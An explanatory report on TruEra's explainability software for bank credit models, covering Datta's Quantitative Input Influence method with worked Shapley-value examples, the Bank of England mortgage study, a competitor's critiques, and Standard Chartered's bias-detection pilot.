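# Anupam Datta and TruEra's work on explainable credit models in banking

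## Why banks need to explain credit models, and what TruEra sold

Anupam Datta is a computer scientist and former Carnegie Mellon University professor who works on methods for explaining the outputs of machine-learning models. In 2019 he co-founded TruEra, which sold software for examining such models to banks, insurers and other large companies. The data company Snowflake bought TruEra's technology in 2024 and hired its founders. Lending was TruEra's standard example of a high-stakes use, because a bank that refuses someone a loan often has to give reasons. Much of the public record on TruEra comes from the company, its partners and its clients, so the source of each claim matters.

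### From an application to a decision

A credit decisioning model scores loan applicants so that a lender can approve, refuse or price a loan. The lender collects data such as income, existing debts, time in the current job and missed payments from the application form and credit records. Each item given to the model is called an input, or feature. The model combines the inputs into a score, typically an estimate of the probability that the applicant will fail to repay. The lender approves applicants whose scores fall on the safe side of a threshold. Will Uppington, TruEra's chief executive, noted in the company's launch post that applicants close to the threshold may get a chance to improve their score with the help of an underwriter, a member of staff who assesses loans.

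The score and the decision need separate explanations. TruEra's *Can your approach to machine learning explainability pass these 4 key tests?* uses the example of an applicant called Jane to distinguish why she received a risk score of 0.63 from why the lender refused her. If the lender refuses everyone who scores above 0.60, an input that added only 0.04 to Jane's score was enough to turn an approval into a refusal. If she had scored 0.90, an input that added the same 0.04 would not have changed the decision.

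Lenders have long used scorecards, which assign points to each input and add them up. Take a made-up card that starts every applicant at 500 points, subtracts 40 for a missed payment in the past year and adds 2 for each year in the current job. A missed payment costs everyone the same 40 points, and anyone holding the card can see this. The usual statistical method behind such a card is logistic regression:

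log(p / (1 − p)) = b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + … + bₙxₙ

Here p is the probability of default, the x's are the inputs, and the b's are weights that a statistician estimates from past loans. Someone who can see the weights can still misjudge how much each input matters. Datta illustrates this with US presidential elections in *Machine Learning Models Require the Right Explanation Framework*, a TruEra article that Snowflake republished in January 2025. California has far more electoral votes than Pennsylvania, but Pennsylvania can go either way and so has more power over who wins. Likewise, an input with a large weight decides few loans if almost every applicant has the same value for it.

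A boosted-tree model is much harder to read. A decision tree is a chain of yes-or-no questions (is income below $30,000? if so, do debts exceed 40% of income?) that ends in a number. An algorithm builds many small trees one after another, fitting each to the errors that the earlier ones left, and the score comes from their sum:

F(x) = f₁(x) + f₂(x) + … + fₘ(x)

When a model has hundreds of trees, an engineer can still print every one, but the printout contains no weight for income. Income may appear in two hundred trees, each time combined with other inputs, so an extra $5,000 a year can lower one applicant's risk score and leave another's unchanged. The people who trained the model did not choose these rules either. Uppington told InformationWeek in *Unmasking the Black Box Problem of Machine Learning* that "the machine learning algorithm is the direct builder of the model."

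Lenders use complex models, even though they are harder to explain, because they can predict better. The structure that makes a simple model readable may also limit its ability to find predictive relationships, according to *AI FAQS*, a guide from FinRegLab, a US non-profit that researches financial technology. *Balancing AI opportunity with explainability in credit risk management*, from the credit bureau Experian, cites a study in which 31% of respondents felt that their organisation could not clearly explain credit decisions to customers.

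A lender can restrict the model, for instance by letting it combine at most three inputs at a time, or keep the complex model and apply an explanation method afterwards. TruEra sold tools for the second approach. The best-known free methods are LIME, which fits a simpler model that imitates the complex one, and SHAP, which credits each input with its average contribution across all possible subsets of the inputs. Both summarize the complex model, and FinRegLab warns that reducing such a model to a readable approximation raises its own trust problem. Bank Underground's *Explainability in machine learning* (2026), a post on the Bank of England's staff blog, argues that a key assumption behind the popular methods distorts the explanations.

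### Who asks, and what they ask

Applicants who are refused credit, the bank's model validators and the bank's supervisor all have reason to ask how a credit model works. FinRegLab adds the bank's executives, who commit capital based on the model's predictions.

In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act requires lenders that refuse credit to send an adverse action notice stating their reasons. In January 2021, in insideHPC's *Federal Reserve Considering Formal Request for Public Feedback*, Datta described what lenders using complex models would have to supply. One kind of method finds the inputs that drove the decision and yields reason codes, such as low income and a high debt-to-income ratio. Another finds a change that would have reversed the decision and yields action codes, such as earning $10,000 more a year. Datta wrote that lenders must provide both reasons and such guidance,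 whereas FinRegLab describes the notice more narrowly, as a statement of the primary bases for the decision. He wrote that lenders especially needed clearer expectations from regulators about the accuracy of these codes, since a method can produce a plausible reason that had little to do with the refusal.

Validators, who work independently of the team that built the model, assess whether the bank should use it at all. Their work is part of model risk management, which means testing, approving and monitoring models so that their errors do not cause harm. They check the model's conceptual soundness, meaning whether its design, assumptions and use of inputs make sense for its purpose, and whether it will still work on new data. In the United States, the Federal Reserve's SR 11-7 guidance provided the framework for this work from 2011 until 2026. The model under review is often a challenger,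 an alternative that the bank tests against the one it currently uses. If a boosted-tree challenger predicts defaults better than the old scorecard, validators still need to know which applicants the two models treat differently, and why.

The supervisor, the public authority that oversees the bank, asks whether the bank has its models under control and whether they comply with the law. Much of that law forbids lenders to discriminate on protected traits, such as race or sex. A model can still discriminate after the trait is deleted from its data, because another input may be a proxy, meaning that it carries information about the trait and can stand in for it. TruEra's example was continuous employment, which can stand in for gender because women more often have gaps in their careers. The company's technical launch post also brought up the Apple credit card. Some women had received much lower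 credit limits than men, and Goldman Sachs, the issuer, replied that it did not base decisions on gender. TruEra responded that this might be true but did not rule out discrimination, because a powerful model can infer gender from other data.

Ordinary statistics are enough to show that a model refuses one group more often than another, but a bank needs an explanation of the model to reduce the gap. As FinRegLab points out, the bank has to know which inputs, or combinations of inputs, produce it.

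### Datta's research and the founding of TruEra

Datta came to work on credit models through research on advertising. From 2014 he and his students at Carnegie Mellon studied bias in automated systems, and their 2015 study of online advertising found that men were more likely than women to see advertisements for high-paying jobs. According to his account in insideHPC's *Genesis of a Model Intelligence Platform* (2021), Datta had expected flawed training data to produce biased models and thought that nobody was doing anything about it. The study did not identify the cause of the bias. TruEra's founders later wrote in the company's launch material that they had lacked the tools to find it, and that this led them to explanation methods. Datta developed several with his graduate student Shayak Sen, including Quantitative Input Influence (QII), a family of measures of how much a model's output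 changes when an input is replaced with other values.

Uppington had met the same problem at the software company Bloomreach, where he sold products whose workings he could not easily explain to buyers. The three joined forces in early 2019. Their company was first called AILens, according to VentureBeat's *Truera applies explainability AI research to grow its model evaluation platform*, and Datta took leave from his professorship to work on it. Uppington became chief executive, Datta president and chief scientist, and Sen chief technology officer. They raised $5.1 million in April 2019 in a round led by the venture firm Greylock, launched publicly in August 2020, and announced a further $12 million that December (TruEra, 2020).

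### What the software did

TruEra's software needed access to a model's predictions but did not depend on its inner workings. It could send the model altered inputs, record how the output changed, and build explanations from the differences. The same tool could therefore examine a scorecard, a boosted-tree model or a neural network, with some extra functions for the last two. The company built screens on top of this tool for comparing candidate models, testing them for unfair bias, monitoring them once in use, and sharing the findings with colleagues who do not write code.

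TruEra's *Machine learning explainability is just the beginning* shows most clearly what a person checking a loan model would see. The checker could start with one refused applicant, Jane, ask what drove the decision, and choose whether to compare her with, say, all applicants or other women. The next view ranked the inputs by their importance across all applicants. Another plot showed how an input's influence changed with its value, and in the article's example it revealed an error. At high debt-to-income ratios, the model's estimate of risk fell as debts rose, the reverse of what any lender would expect. A validator who saw only the model's overall accuracy could easily have missed this error.

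In another of the article's examples, a credit model's predictions shifted after the COVID-19 pandemic began, and the software traced most of the shift to two inputs, annual income and the purpose of the loan. In a different example, the software identified marital status as the main contributor to a gap between male and female applicants. A data scientist then checked the training data and found that the men in it were four times as likely to be married as the women, which did not reflect the real population. TruEra published these cases as illustrations and did not name any lenders.

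Uppington also claimed in the launch post that TruEra's method was the fastest and most accurate way to explain models across the widest set of business uses, and that free alternatives fell short. He offered no measurements and promised more detail later.

TruEra was more careful about the value of explanation itself. In its technical launch post, the company described explainability as "necessary but not sufficient to provide model intelligence", its term for the information needed to judge a model's quality. Uppington's companion post credits the technical piece to "my co-founders", meaning Datta and Sen, and that piece mentions the team's years as faculty and researchers at Carnegie Mellon. Datta expressed a similar view in the article with the loan examples, which he wrote with Shameek Kundu, then TruEra's head of finance and chief strategy officer, and the research engineer Divya Gopinath.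 They wrote that explainability "is rarely an end in itself" and treated it as a way to test, debug and monitor models.

This is a modest position for a company that sold explanations, and it is correct. The software may accurately report that a model refused Jane credit because of her debts, even if the debt figures are wrong or the model has learned a pattern that no longer holds. Carnegie Mellon University's *Explainability*, a chapter of a textbook on machine-learning engineering, also argues that an explanation shows how a model used its inputs to reach a decision, but not whether the model is right.

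### Clients in finance

Standard Chartered, an international bank based in London, is the client whose credit work with TruEra is public. The main source on other clients is the letter in which Datta, Sen and Uppington announced TruEra's sale to Snowflake. The customers they thanked include three more financial firms: Zurich Insurance, Union Bank and KBC, a Belgian banking group. They did not specify which of the several banks called Union Bank they meant, or what any of the three firms used the software for. There appears to be no public account of any of the three using it to examine a credit model. The founders also mentioned large companies that they could not name. This fits an earlier report in FinSMEs (2020) that several Fortune 100 companies in banking and insurance, also unnamed, were already using the software.

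Intel's *TruEra’s Model Observability Solution Helps a Major European Bank Deploy Trusted AI* (2023) is a case study of an unnamed large bank that wanted to deploy hundreds of models for purposes including loan processing and fraud prevention. KBC fits the description, but so do many other banks. The study credits TruEra with speeding up the bank's testing and approval of models but gives no figures for that bank. TruEra supplied the headline figure, a reduction of up to 30% in the effort of testing and internal review, which refers to its customers in general. Intel made the processors on which the software ran, so both companies had an interest in presenting the results favorably.

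### The sale to Snowflake

On 22 May 2024 Snowflake announced with its quarterly results that it intended to "acquire certain technology assets and hire key employees" from TruEra. As worded, the deal was narrower than a purchase of the whole company. CIO Dive reported that Snowflake's chief financial officer put the number of employees at 35. The parties did not disclose the terms, according to VentureBeat's *Snowflake acquires TruEra to deliver LLM observability inside data cloud*, and no price seems to have become public since.

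The announcement did not mention credit. Snowflake wrote that it wanted TruEra's tools for evaluating and monitoring machine-learning models and, above all, applications built on large language models, the technology behind chatbots. TruEra already offered TruLens, a free library for testing such applications. There appears to be no public record of Snowflake selling a product for credit models based on TruEra's software, or of what happened to the software that banks were already using. The article that Snowflake republished in 2025 still refers to "our own QII explanation framework" and still uses the example of Jane, who did not get her loan.

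Datta is now a Principal Research Scientist at Snowflake and leads its AI research, according to his staff profile there, *Anupam Datta*. He was on the Carnegie Mellon faculty from 2007 to 2022, in later years as a tenured professor of electrical and computer engineering and computer science. He teaches a course on trustworthy AI at Stanford, where he earned his doctorate. He currently researches how to evaluate, optimise and secure AI agents that work with data and write code.

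## How the influence of an input is measured, and the Bank of England mortgage study

*Algorithmic Transparency via Quantitative Input Influence*, a 2016 paper by Datta, Sen and Zick, introduced the QII framework that TruEra brought to banks. The framework was designed to use only a model's predictions and a dataset of the people the model scores.

### Replacing one input

Their running example is a moving company that uses a model to decide whom to hire. Gender and lifting ability are both inputs, and the men in the data lift more on average. The model accepts 20% of the women. The analyst cannot tell from hiring rates alone which input lowers women's acceptance rate, because the two vary together. When the analyst replaces each woman's gender with a random value and reruns the model, the share of women accepted stays the same. Replacing their lifting ability raises the share, so the model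 was using lifting ability. This matters legally because an employer may be able to defend a strength test as a business necessity.

The general method follows the same steps. The analyst chooses a quantity of interest, Q, which is a number that describes the model's behaviour, such as the share of women it accepts. The analyst then replaces input i with random draws from the values in the dataset and leaves every other input alone. The influence of i is the difference:

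influence(i) = Q(original) − Q(with i replaced)

A negative influence means that the input's actual values hold Q down, as lifting ability does for the women.

To explain a single loan decision, the analyst sets Q to that applicant's chance of approval, which is 0 if the model refused her. If the model would approve her 30% of the time when random draws replace her income, the influence of her income is 0 − 0.3 = −0.3. The analyst can also average over all applicants to rank the inputs, or set Q to the gap between two groups' approval rates to look for bias.

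Datta and colleagues compared this measure of influence with ordinary measures of association. They trained models on US census data to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year, once with gender as an input and once without. For logistic regression, removing gender barely changed its correlation with the prediction, which went from 0.218 to 0.215, but reduced its influence from 0.036 to 0. The influence of an input that a model doesn't receive is zero by definition. An analyst relying on the correlation would have suspected both models equally of using gender directly.

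### Replacing several inputs

Replacing one input at a time often shows no influence on a model's decision. Datta and colleagues examined 19,537 people in the census data and found that, for more than half of them, replacing any single input left the decision unchanged. This is partly because the decision is yes or no. A change in income would usually shift a score a little, even if the applicant stayed on the same side of the threshold.

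They therefore extended the definition to sets of inputs. To find the influence of income and debt together, the analyst replaces both with those of one randomly drawn person, so that the new values fit each other. Once the analyst has replaced income, the added effect of debt is the influence of the pair minus the influence of income alone.

That added effect depends on which inputs the analyst has replaced before. The Shapley value, which the economist Lloyd Shapley devised for dividing a group's earnings among its members, deals with this by averaging over every possible order:

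Shapley value of i = average over all orders of [influence(S and i) − influence(S)]

Here S is the set of inputs that come before i in the order. Datta and colleagues justify this choice with three axioms:

- **Symmetry:** two inputs that always have the same effect, whatever else the analyst has replaced, receive the same value.
- **Efficiency:** the values of all inputs add up to the influence of replacing everything at once.
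- **Monotonicity:** if an input's added effects in one situation are all at least as large as in another, its value is at least as large too.

The Shapley value is the only measure that satisfies all three. Shapley's own proof used a different axiom, additivity, which requires the values for two combined problems to be the sums of the values for each. Datta and colleagues thought additivity made little sense for influence and chose monotonicity instead. Both sets of axioms give the same formula, so the values are still additive. The researchers also accept that other ways of averaging are reasonable and that the choice involves a judgment about which combinations of inputs should count.

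### A worked example

Suppose a model approves a loan only if income is high and debt is low. Half of all applicants have high income and half have low debt, independently of each other, so the model approves a quarter of them. Consider two applicants it refuses. Both have low income, but one has low debt and the other high debt.

| Inputs replaced | Low income, low debt: chance of approval | Influence | Low income, high debt: chance of approval | Influence |
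|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | | 0 | |
| Income | 1/2 | −1/2 | 0 | 0 |
| Debt | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Both | 1/4 | −1/4 | 1/4 | −1/4 |

For the applicant with low debt, income adds −1/2 if the analyst replaces it first and −1/4 − 0 = −1/4 if the analyst replaces debt first. The average, −3/8, is the Shapley value of income. Debt adds 0 when it is replaced first and −1/4 − (−1/2) = +1/4 when it is replaced second, so its Shapley value is +1/8. Her low income counted against her, and her low debt counted slightly in her favour. The two values sum to −1/4, the difference between her result (0) and the average approval rate (1/4).

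The applicant with high debt is like the people in the census data for whom no single change made any difference. Income and debt each have zero influence alone, because the other problem remains. Replacing both gives an influence of −1/4, which the Shapley value splits evenly, assigning −1/8 to each.

These numbers depend on the comparison group. The random draws above came from all applicants, most of whom the model also refuses. If the analyst draws only from approved applicants, who all have high income and low debt, the first applicant's influence values become −1 for income and 0 for debt. Her low debt no longer counts in her favor, since everyone in the comparison group also has low debt. *The Explanation Game* (2019) reports a similar effect in a model of loans from Lending Club, a US online lender. The explanation of one rejected application changed considerably when it was based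 on a comparison with accepted applications only. Comparing with approved applicants is better for someone who wants to know why she was refused a loan, and a bank should state which comparison group it used.

With two inputs there are only two orders to average. The census data had 13 inputs, which makes about 6.2 billion orders, so Datta and colleagues estimated the values from random samples. The number of samples needed depends on the precision the analyst wants, not on the size of the dataset. The team used 37,000 samples, enough to keep the chance of an error larger than 0.01 below 5%. On a computer with 4 GB of memory, a report on one person took about 9 seconds for a forest of decision trees and 42 minutes for a kernel support vector machine, a type of model that is slow to produce each prediction.

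### The case of Mr. X

The 2016 paper includes reports on three people whose results looked surprising. The first, "Mr. X", was a 23-year-old with an 11th-grade education who worked in craft and repair. His country was listed as Vietnam. The model classified him as a low earner even though he had capital gains of $14,344 and only 2.1% of people with gains above $10,000 had low incomes. He might have suspected that his ethnicity or country of origin was the reason. According to the Shapley values, the reasons were his marital status, his position in the household (he was recorded as someone's child) and his education.

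This would clear up Mr. X's suspicion without making the decision acceptable. US law forbids lenders to discriminate by marital status, so a lender using such a model would learn from the report that it had a different legal problem. The three reports are illustrations, and the researchers did not test whether people like Mr. X would understand them.

### Six million mortgages

The method's best-known trial in finance is *Machine learning explainability in finance* (Bracke, Datta and colleagues, 2019), which uses it to explain a model that predicts mortgage defaults. The Bank of England published the study in August 2019 as Staff Working Paper 816. The series presents research in progress to invite debate, so the study was not a statement of the Bank's policy. Carsten Jung worked at the Bank, and Philippe Bracke was at the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates how UK financial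 firms treat their customers. EconPapers lists their co-authors, Datta and Sen, at Carnegie Mellon, although the two had co-founded TruEra earlier that year.

The study used data on 6 million UK mortgages, as Jung and Bracke (2019) explained on the Bank's staff blog. Its boosted-tree model predicted well and was more accurate than simple decision trees, according to the FCA's *Explaining why the computer says ‘no’* (2019), a preview that Bracke and Jung wrote with the FCA's head of research. The preview gives no accuracy figure, so it does not show how much predictive power a lender would lose by choosing a readable model.

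The team computed Shapley values for individual mortgages and averaged thousands of them to find the main drivers of predicted default, the strongest of which was the age of the mortgage. The paper's abstract also highlights the current interest rate and the loan-to-value ratio, which is the size of the loan relative to the price of the property. According to the abstract, these drivers agree with earlier research in economics, which is reassuring because a model that relied on something bizarre would have shown different drivers. The abstract describes them as drivers of mortgage defaults, but the method can only identify drivers of the model's predictions. Lenders often charge riskier borrowers more, so a model may use a high interest rate as a sign of risk even where the rate does not cause the default.

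Jung and Bracke also compared the boosted trees with a simple linear model. The two models had very similar main drivers, with a few exceptions such as the weight of the interest rate, but the drivers affected their predictions in different ways. The researchers plotted each borrower's interest rate against its influence on the prediction. The result was a straight line for the linear model and a muddled band of dots that rose and fell for the boosted trees. A bank manager could learn from the boosted trees' plot that the interest rate matters, but would struggle to describe the relationship.

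An overall average can also mislead, because the explanations varied significantly between groups of loans. In the worked example, debt has a value of +1/8 for one refused applicant and −1/8 for the other, so its average is zero even though the model used it in both cases. Bracke and colleagues dealt with this by using a clustering algorithm to sort the loans into groups with similar explanations. A validator can then examine each group's drivers separately.

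Finally, the team ran simulations on data unlike anything in the model's training or test sets. Jung and Bracke illustrate the difficulty with an interest rate of 10%, far outside the range they plotted. A linear model extends its line to that rate, while a tree model treats every rate above its highest cut-off the same way. Nobody can tell how a tree model will behave in new conditions without testing it there. This would matter most to a lender when interest rates rise sharply, because that is when it most needs its default predictions to hold.

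Bracke and colleagues conclude that notable uncertainties about the model remain and that the people who rely on it should know about them. The FCA preview also warned that explanation algorithms may offer only indicative insight, which may not be enough for consumers, firms or regulators. The study is good evidence that the method can run on a realistic problem and give plausible answers, but weaker evidence that the answers are right, because nobody knows the true explanation of a boosted-tree model's predictions to compare them with. FCA researchers have since returned to the subject in *Mortgage arrears risk among UK first-time buyers* (2026), which mainly uses survival analysis, a standard statistical method for estimating the time until an event, and includes a gradient-boosted model for comparison.

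### A competitor's objections

Scott Zoldi, chief analytics officer of the credit-scoring firm FICO, attacked the study's methods in the trade press. FICO sells models designed to be readable, whereas TruEra sold explanations of models that are not, so Zoldi had a commercial reason to find fault, though his objections should still be judged on their merits. FICO's blog post *Bank of England Validates Need for Explainable AI* presents the study as support for the company's approach and promotes its own explanation tools.

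QII can explain individual decisions as well as a model's overall behaviour. The 2016 definition covers individual decisions, and the report on Mr. X is an example. In the mortgage study, the overall drivers were themselves averages of individual explanations. The most serious criticism of QII, that it works only at a global level and so cannot be used to tell applicants why a bank refused them, is therefore wrong. Zoldi extends this criticism to every method in the paper in *Not all explainable AI is created equal*. Staff in the model risk department of the US bank Wells Fargo later used Shapley values to identify the inputs responsible for a particular refusal (Nair, Feng and colleagues, 2022, *Explaining Adverse Actions in Credit Decisions Using Shapley Decomposition*).

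Zoldi, who discussed Shapley values separately from QII, also found it unclear how the study used them. According to the abstract, the researchers used the two together, intervening on the inputs to measure influence and averaging the results with the Shapley value.

A better objection is that these methods do not reveal the non-linear relationships inside a model. This is true of Shapley values on their own. Imagine a second lender whose model adds a quarter of a point for high income and a quarter of a point for low debt. The applicant with low income and high debt would again get −1/8 for each input, the same values as under the rule that requires both, although the two models work differently. QII can distinguish them, but only if the analyst also looks at the single-input influences, which are 0 under the first model and −1/8 under the second. With dozens of inputs there are far too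 many combinations to inspect, and Zoldi is right that a model built to be readable avoids this problem, though it is often somewhat less accurate.

Zoldi's strongest point is that the random replacements test the model on combinations of data that do not occur in reality. Bank Underground gives loan amount and monthly repayment as an example of inputs that move together. If an analyst replaces only the repayment, a £300,000 mortgage may have a repayment of £150 a month. The model was never trained on such a case, but it will still return a prediction, and that prediction enters the explanation.

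Datta and colleagues broke these links deliberately, because doing so lets the analyst in the hiring example separate gender from lifting ability. The alternative is to draw only values that are realistic given the applicant's other data. That avoids impossible borrowers, but gender could then appear to influence a decision based entirely on lifting ability, since it carries information about how much a person can lift. Realistic draws are also hard to produce when there are many inputs. Independent replacement is the more sensible way to test whether a model uses a particular input, but its results depend on how the model behaves where there are no data to check it.

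This can cause problems even when the model predicts well. *Stability theory of game-theoretic group feature explanations for machine learning models* (2021) shows mathematically that when inputs depend on each other, two models that fit the same data similarly well can receive very different explanations from methods of this kind. A validator comparing a challenger model with the current one might then see different reasons given for nearly the same decisions. Bank staff have also found in simulations that SHAP and similar tools rank inputs less reliably when the inputs are correlated.

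One remedy is to explain related inputs as a group. QII already allows this, since an analyst can replace the loan amount and the repayment together, drawing both from the same real borrower. This rules out the £150 repayment on a £300,000 loan, although the pair may still be inconsistent with the applicant's income. Someone also has to decide which inputs to group, and Bank Underground warns that this can become a research task in itself when many inputs are correlated.

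## The Standard Chartered project and the search for hidden bias

The Bank of England study used a mortgage model that researchers had built for a paper. A year later, TruEra was examining a model that a commercial bank hoped to use for lending.

### The pilot of August 2020

Standard Chartered announced the project on 4 August 2020 in a press release, *Partnering with Truera to tackle unjust bias in AI assisted decision making*. The bank wanted to use machine learning for its core credit decisions in several markets. It wrote that data scientists often find it hard to explain in detail how such models produce their decisions, and that validating the models can take longer. It had therefore asked TruEra to help create a tool that would show how a model produced its decisions and let the bank identify and reduce unjust bias.

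TruEra worked with the bank's retail analytics, risk, digital and technology teams on one of the bank's challenger models for credit decisions. The model used traditional data and, with clients' consent, alternative data (information from outside the usual credit records). The bank said the resulting software could pinpoint the inputs that influenced a risk score and look for correlations that might make a seemingly neutral input a proxy for race or gender. It did not name the method. Bennion (2020) reported in *StanChart Courts Tech To Tackle AI Bias* that TruEra's developers based the platform on causality and cooperative game theory, which is consistent with QII and the Shapley value.

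The bank announced no findings. It did not name the market or the type of model, explain how it measured fairness, or say whether the model was biased or whether anyone had changed it. It said the software could look for proxies but did not claim that it had found one, so the headline phrase "to tackle unjust bias" describes an aim rather than a result.

### What the bank disclosed later

Sam Kumar, the bank's global head of analytics and data management, explained in two interviews how it chose TruEra. He told InformationWeek that the bank had considered a handful of companies. It did not want to replace its machine-learning platform, so it looked for a tool that would work alongside it and let staff evaluate models in a separate environment. American Banker's *Standard Chartered tests AI to size up young borrowers*, which appears to date from around the end of 2020, reports that there were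 three candidates and that the bank ran trials over six to eight months. Kumar attributed the choice to shared values on fairness, TruEra's knowledge of the regulations and the academic research behind its technology. Neither interview compares how accurate the vendors' explanations were.

The model used about 140 inputs, and Kumar told InformationWeek that TruEra's analysis had shown that the bank could remove 20 to 30 of them without material effect. Removing them would still reduce some potential systemic biases. He pointed out that a bank does not hold the same data on every applicant. For instance, a 22-year-old whose credit cards were in their parents' names may lack some of the usual records.

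It is not obvious how removing these inputs could do both, because removing an input that barely affects the model's predictions can barely affect the gap between two groups' approval rates. The inputs may have mattered only for a few applicants, such as young people with gaps in their records, whose results would hardly change an average over everyone. Or Kumar may have meant that the bank could retrain the model without the inputs and predict defaults equally well, though the retrained model might then reproduce the bias through other inputs. He did not specify which he meant, or whether the bank removed any inputs.

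The bank had previously relied on credit bureau data and traditional techniques such as logistic regression. American Banker also reported that, after testing its new models in one country for 12 months, the bank had begun to approve some applicants it would once have rejected, while defaults stayed at a similar level. Kumar declined to give numbers. The results are encouraging for the new models, although 12 months is a short time to judge a loan. They are hardly evidence about TruEra's software, because the bank was changing its modelling techniques and its data at the same time.

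Rayid Ghani, a professor of machine learning at Carnegie Mellon, also pointed out in the same article that a lender learns who repays only from the people it has lent to. A model trained on its records therefore cannot show whether a type of applicant the lender always refused would have repaid. Explaining the model does not supply this information. To get it, the bank has to lend to some of these applicants and see whether they repay, as Standard Chartered did, at least in part, in its test.

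Neither interview identifies the country where the bank ran the pilot. American Banker lists India, Indonesia, Malaysia and Vietnam as places where the bank has many young customers, but does not identify any of them as the test market. Kumar did not specify the kind of machine-learning model, the fairness measure or any bias that the pilot uncovered. He said the bank excludes gender, marital status, religion and race from its credit evaluations, but that other data, such as buying patterns, can still correlate with gender. He did not list age among the excluded attributes, although eliminating age bias was one of the bank's aims.

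### How to tell whether a proxy matters

If buying patterns correlate with gender, they could act as a proxy for it. The correlation alone does not show that they contribute to a difference in lending. To test for that, Datta and colleagues applied their influence measure, which replaces an input with random values and records what changes, to the gap between two groups. They define this gap, the group disparity, as:

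disparity = |approval rate inside the group − approval rate outside it|

The influence of input i on the gap is then:

influence on disparity(i) = disparity(original) − disparity(with i replaced)

A positive result means that the input's actual values widen the gap, and a negative result means that they narrow it.

Suppose equal numbers of men and women apply to a lender whose model approves only applicants with continuous employment, and approves all of them. If 80% of the men and 50% of the women have continuous employment, the disparity in approval rates is 0.30. If an analyst replaces each applicant's employment record with one drawn at random from all applicants, the model approves 65% of each group. The gap disappears, so the influence of employment on it is 0.30 − 0 = 0.30. Suppose the data also include where applicants shop, which differs even more between men and women, but the model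 ignores this input. Replacing it changes nothing, so its influence is zero. An analyst looking for correlations with gender would flag the shopping data first, although only employment contributes to the gap.

Deleting the protected trait does not solve the problem, as the 2016 experiment on US census data illustrates. When Datta and colleagues removed gender from their logistic regression model, gender's own influence fell to zero, but the disparity between the sexes only went from 0.286 to 0.295. The researchers call this figure a ratio in one place and a difference in another, but the change is small either way. The gap remained because other inputs carried enough information about gender. Removing gender had larger effects on two other kinds of model. The figure fell from 0.377 to 0.312 for a kernel support vector machine, making it fairer by this measure, and rose from 0.302 to 0.377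 for a decision tree, making it less fair.

To find the inputs responsible, the researchers measured each one's influence on the gap between the sexes, apparently in a forest of decision trees that still had sex among its inputs. Marital status contributed most. Replacing it reduced the gap by 0.09, compared with 0.07 for sex itself and about 0.02 for occupation, age or working hours. (The researchers plot these reductions as negative numbers, although their own formula makes them positive.)

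Replacing a person's position in the household, by contrast, widened the gap by 0.09. This input takes values such as husband, wife and own child, so it overlaps heavily with marital status. Replacing it at random creates records that describe someone as both a husband and never married. An analyst should replace the two inputs together before concluding that one widens the gap and the other narrows it.

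An input can also correlate with a protected trait and still make decisions more equal. Datta and colleagues trained a second model on a survey of young Americans to predict who had a history of arrests. Drug history correlated with race, yet replacing it with random values increased the racial disparity by 0.08. A bank that tried to reduce disparity by deleting every input correlated with race could therefore increase it.

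Such results are hard to check because normally nobody knows in advance what causes a trained model's disparity. In one test, the researchers knew the cause because they had planted the discrimination themselves. They gave the people in the census data random ZIP codes, picked a fraction of those codes, and assigned a negative result to everyone in the protected group who had one of them. As they increased the fraction, the measured influence of gender on the results rose almost in proportion. This is good evidence that the method detects direct discrimination, but it doesn't test the search for proxies, because random ZIP codes carry no information about gender.

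Standard Chartered's announcement mentions only one way of finding proxies, a search for correlations. Kumar went further, telling American Banker that the software let the bank explain which data contributed materially to a decision and ensure that it was not reintroducing bias indirectly. Neither account shows that the pilot measured how much any input affected a gap between groups.

### Which proxies are unjust

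Even if continuous employment accounts for the whole gap in the example, it may still be a good predictor of repayment. Whether the lender may use it depends on the law and on what people consider fair, which the formula does not include. Datta and colleagues give the example of SAT scores, which people largely accepted as a basis for university admission in 2016 even though the scores may be proxies for several protected traits. Some universities had dropped them for that reason. Uppington took the same view in American Banker, saying that a bank needs to know why a model accepts women at a lower rate before it can decide whether the difference is justified.

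Someone also has to choose the fairness measure. Under a US rule of thumb for hiring, one group's selection rate should be at least 80% of the other's. Datta and colleagues used the difference between the rates because the ratio is unstable when few people succeed. The choice can change whether a model appears fair, so a bank that calls its model fair without naming the measure tells the public very little. If a lender approves 4% of men and 2% of women, the difference is only two percentage points, but the ratio is 50%.

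All these measures require the analyst to know which group each applicant belongs to, even if the model never receives that information. A bank without such data can ask applicants to provide it voluntarily, and keep the answers away from the model and the lending staff. It can also estimate the trait, for example from names and addresses, but errors make the test less accurate. If two groups are the same size and the method puts 20% of people in the wrong one at random, the measured gap is 1 − 2 × 0.2 = 60% of the true gap, so a real gap of 0.30 looks like 0.18. Non-random errors can make the gap look larger or smaller than it is. Kumar told American Banker that Standard Chartered had always tried to trace bias to variables like gender and race. The bank presumably held or estimated some of this data, but he did not explain how.

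Small groups raise a further problem if the bank publishes its results, because they could reveal something about individuals. Adding random noise protects those individuals. Datta and colleagues found that the noise did negligible harm to results for large groups, but for a group of 271 people it exceeded their limit for a useful result about 13% of the time.

### The Veritas consortium

Standard Chartered and TruEra next worked together in Singapore, on a project led by the country's central bank and financial regulator. The regulator had issued 14 principles on fairness, ethics, accountability and transparency in the use of AI in 2018, according to Linklaters' *Singapore MAS consortium releases comprehensive AI risk management handbook*. In 2019 it launched Veritas, a consortium of banks, insurers and technology firms, to turn the principles into methods that firms could apply to their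 own models.

Veritas first addressed fairness, with credit scoring as one of its two test cases. Finextra's *Monetary Authority of Singapore begins collation of fairness metrics* reported that the credit scoring work went to the Singaporean bank UOB and the company Element AI. In March 2021, TruEra announced that it would co-lead the transparency group in the second phase, represented by Datta and Shameek Kundu (Truera, 2021).

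Kundu had been chief data officer at Standard Chartered, where he led the adoption of AI in credit and other areas, and he had helped draft the regulator's AI guidelines in 2018. TruEra presented him as a former customer when it hired him, according to SalesTechStar's *Former customer joins Truera to help expand its market presence globally*. This means that the bank and its supplier had close ties when they wrote the transparency method, so their work should not count as an independent endorsement of TruEra's approach. There is nothing improper in these ties, and Kundu's experience on both sides was probably useful.

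In the March announcement, TruEra also said its platform was deployed at "a number of Fortune 100 customers, including global bank Standard Chartered". The Fortune 100 ranks US companies, so the British bank cannot be one of them. TruEra did not say whether the bank was using the software on models that made live credit decisions.

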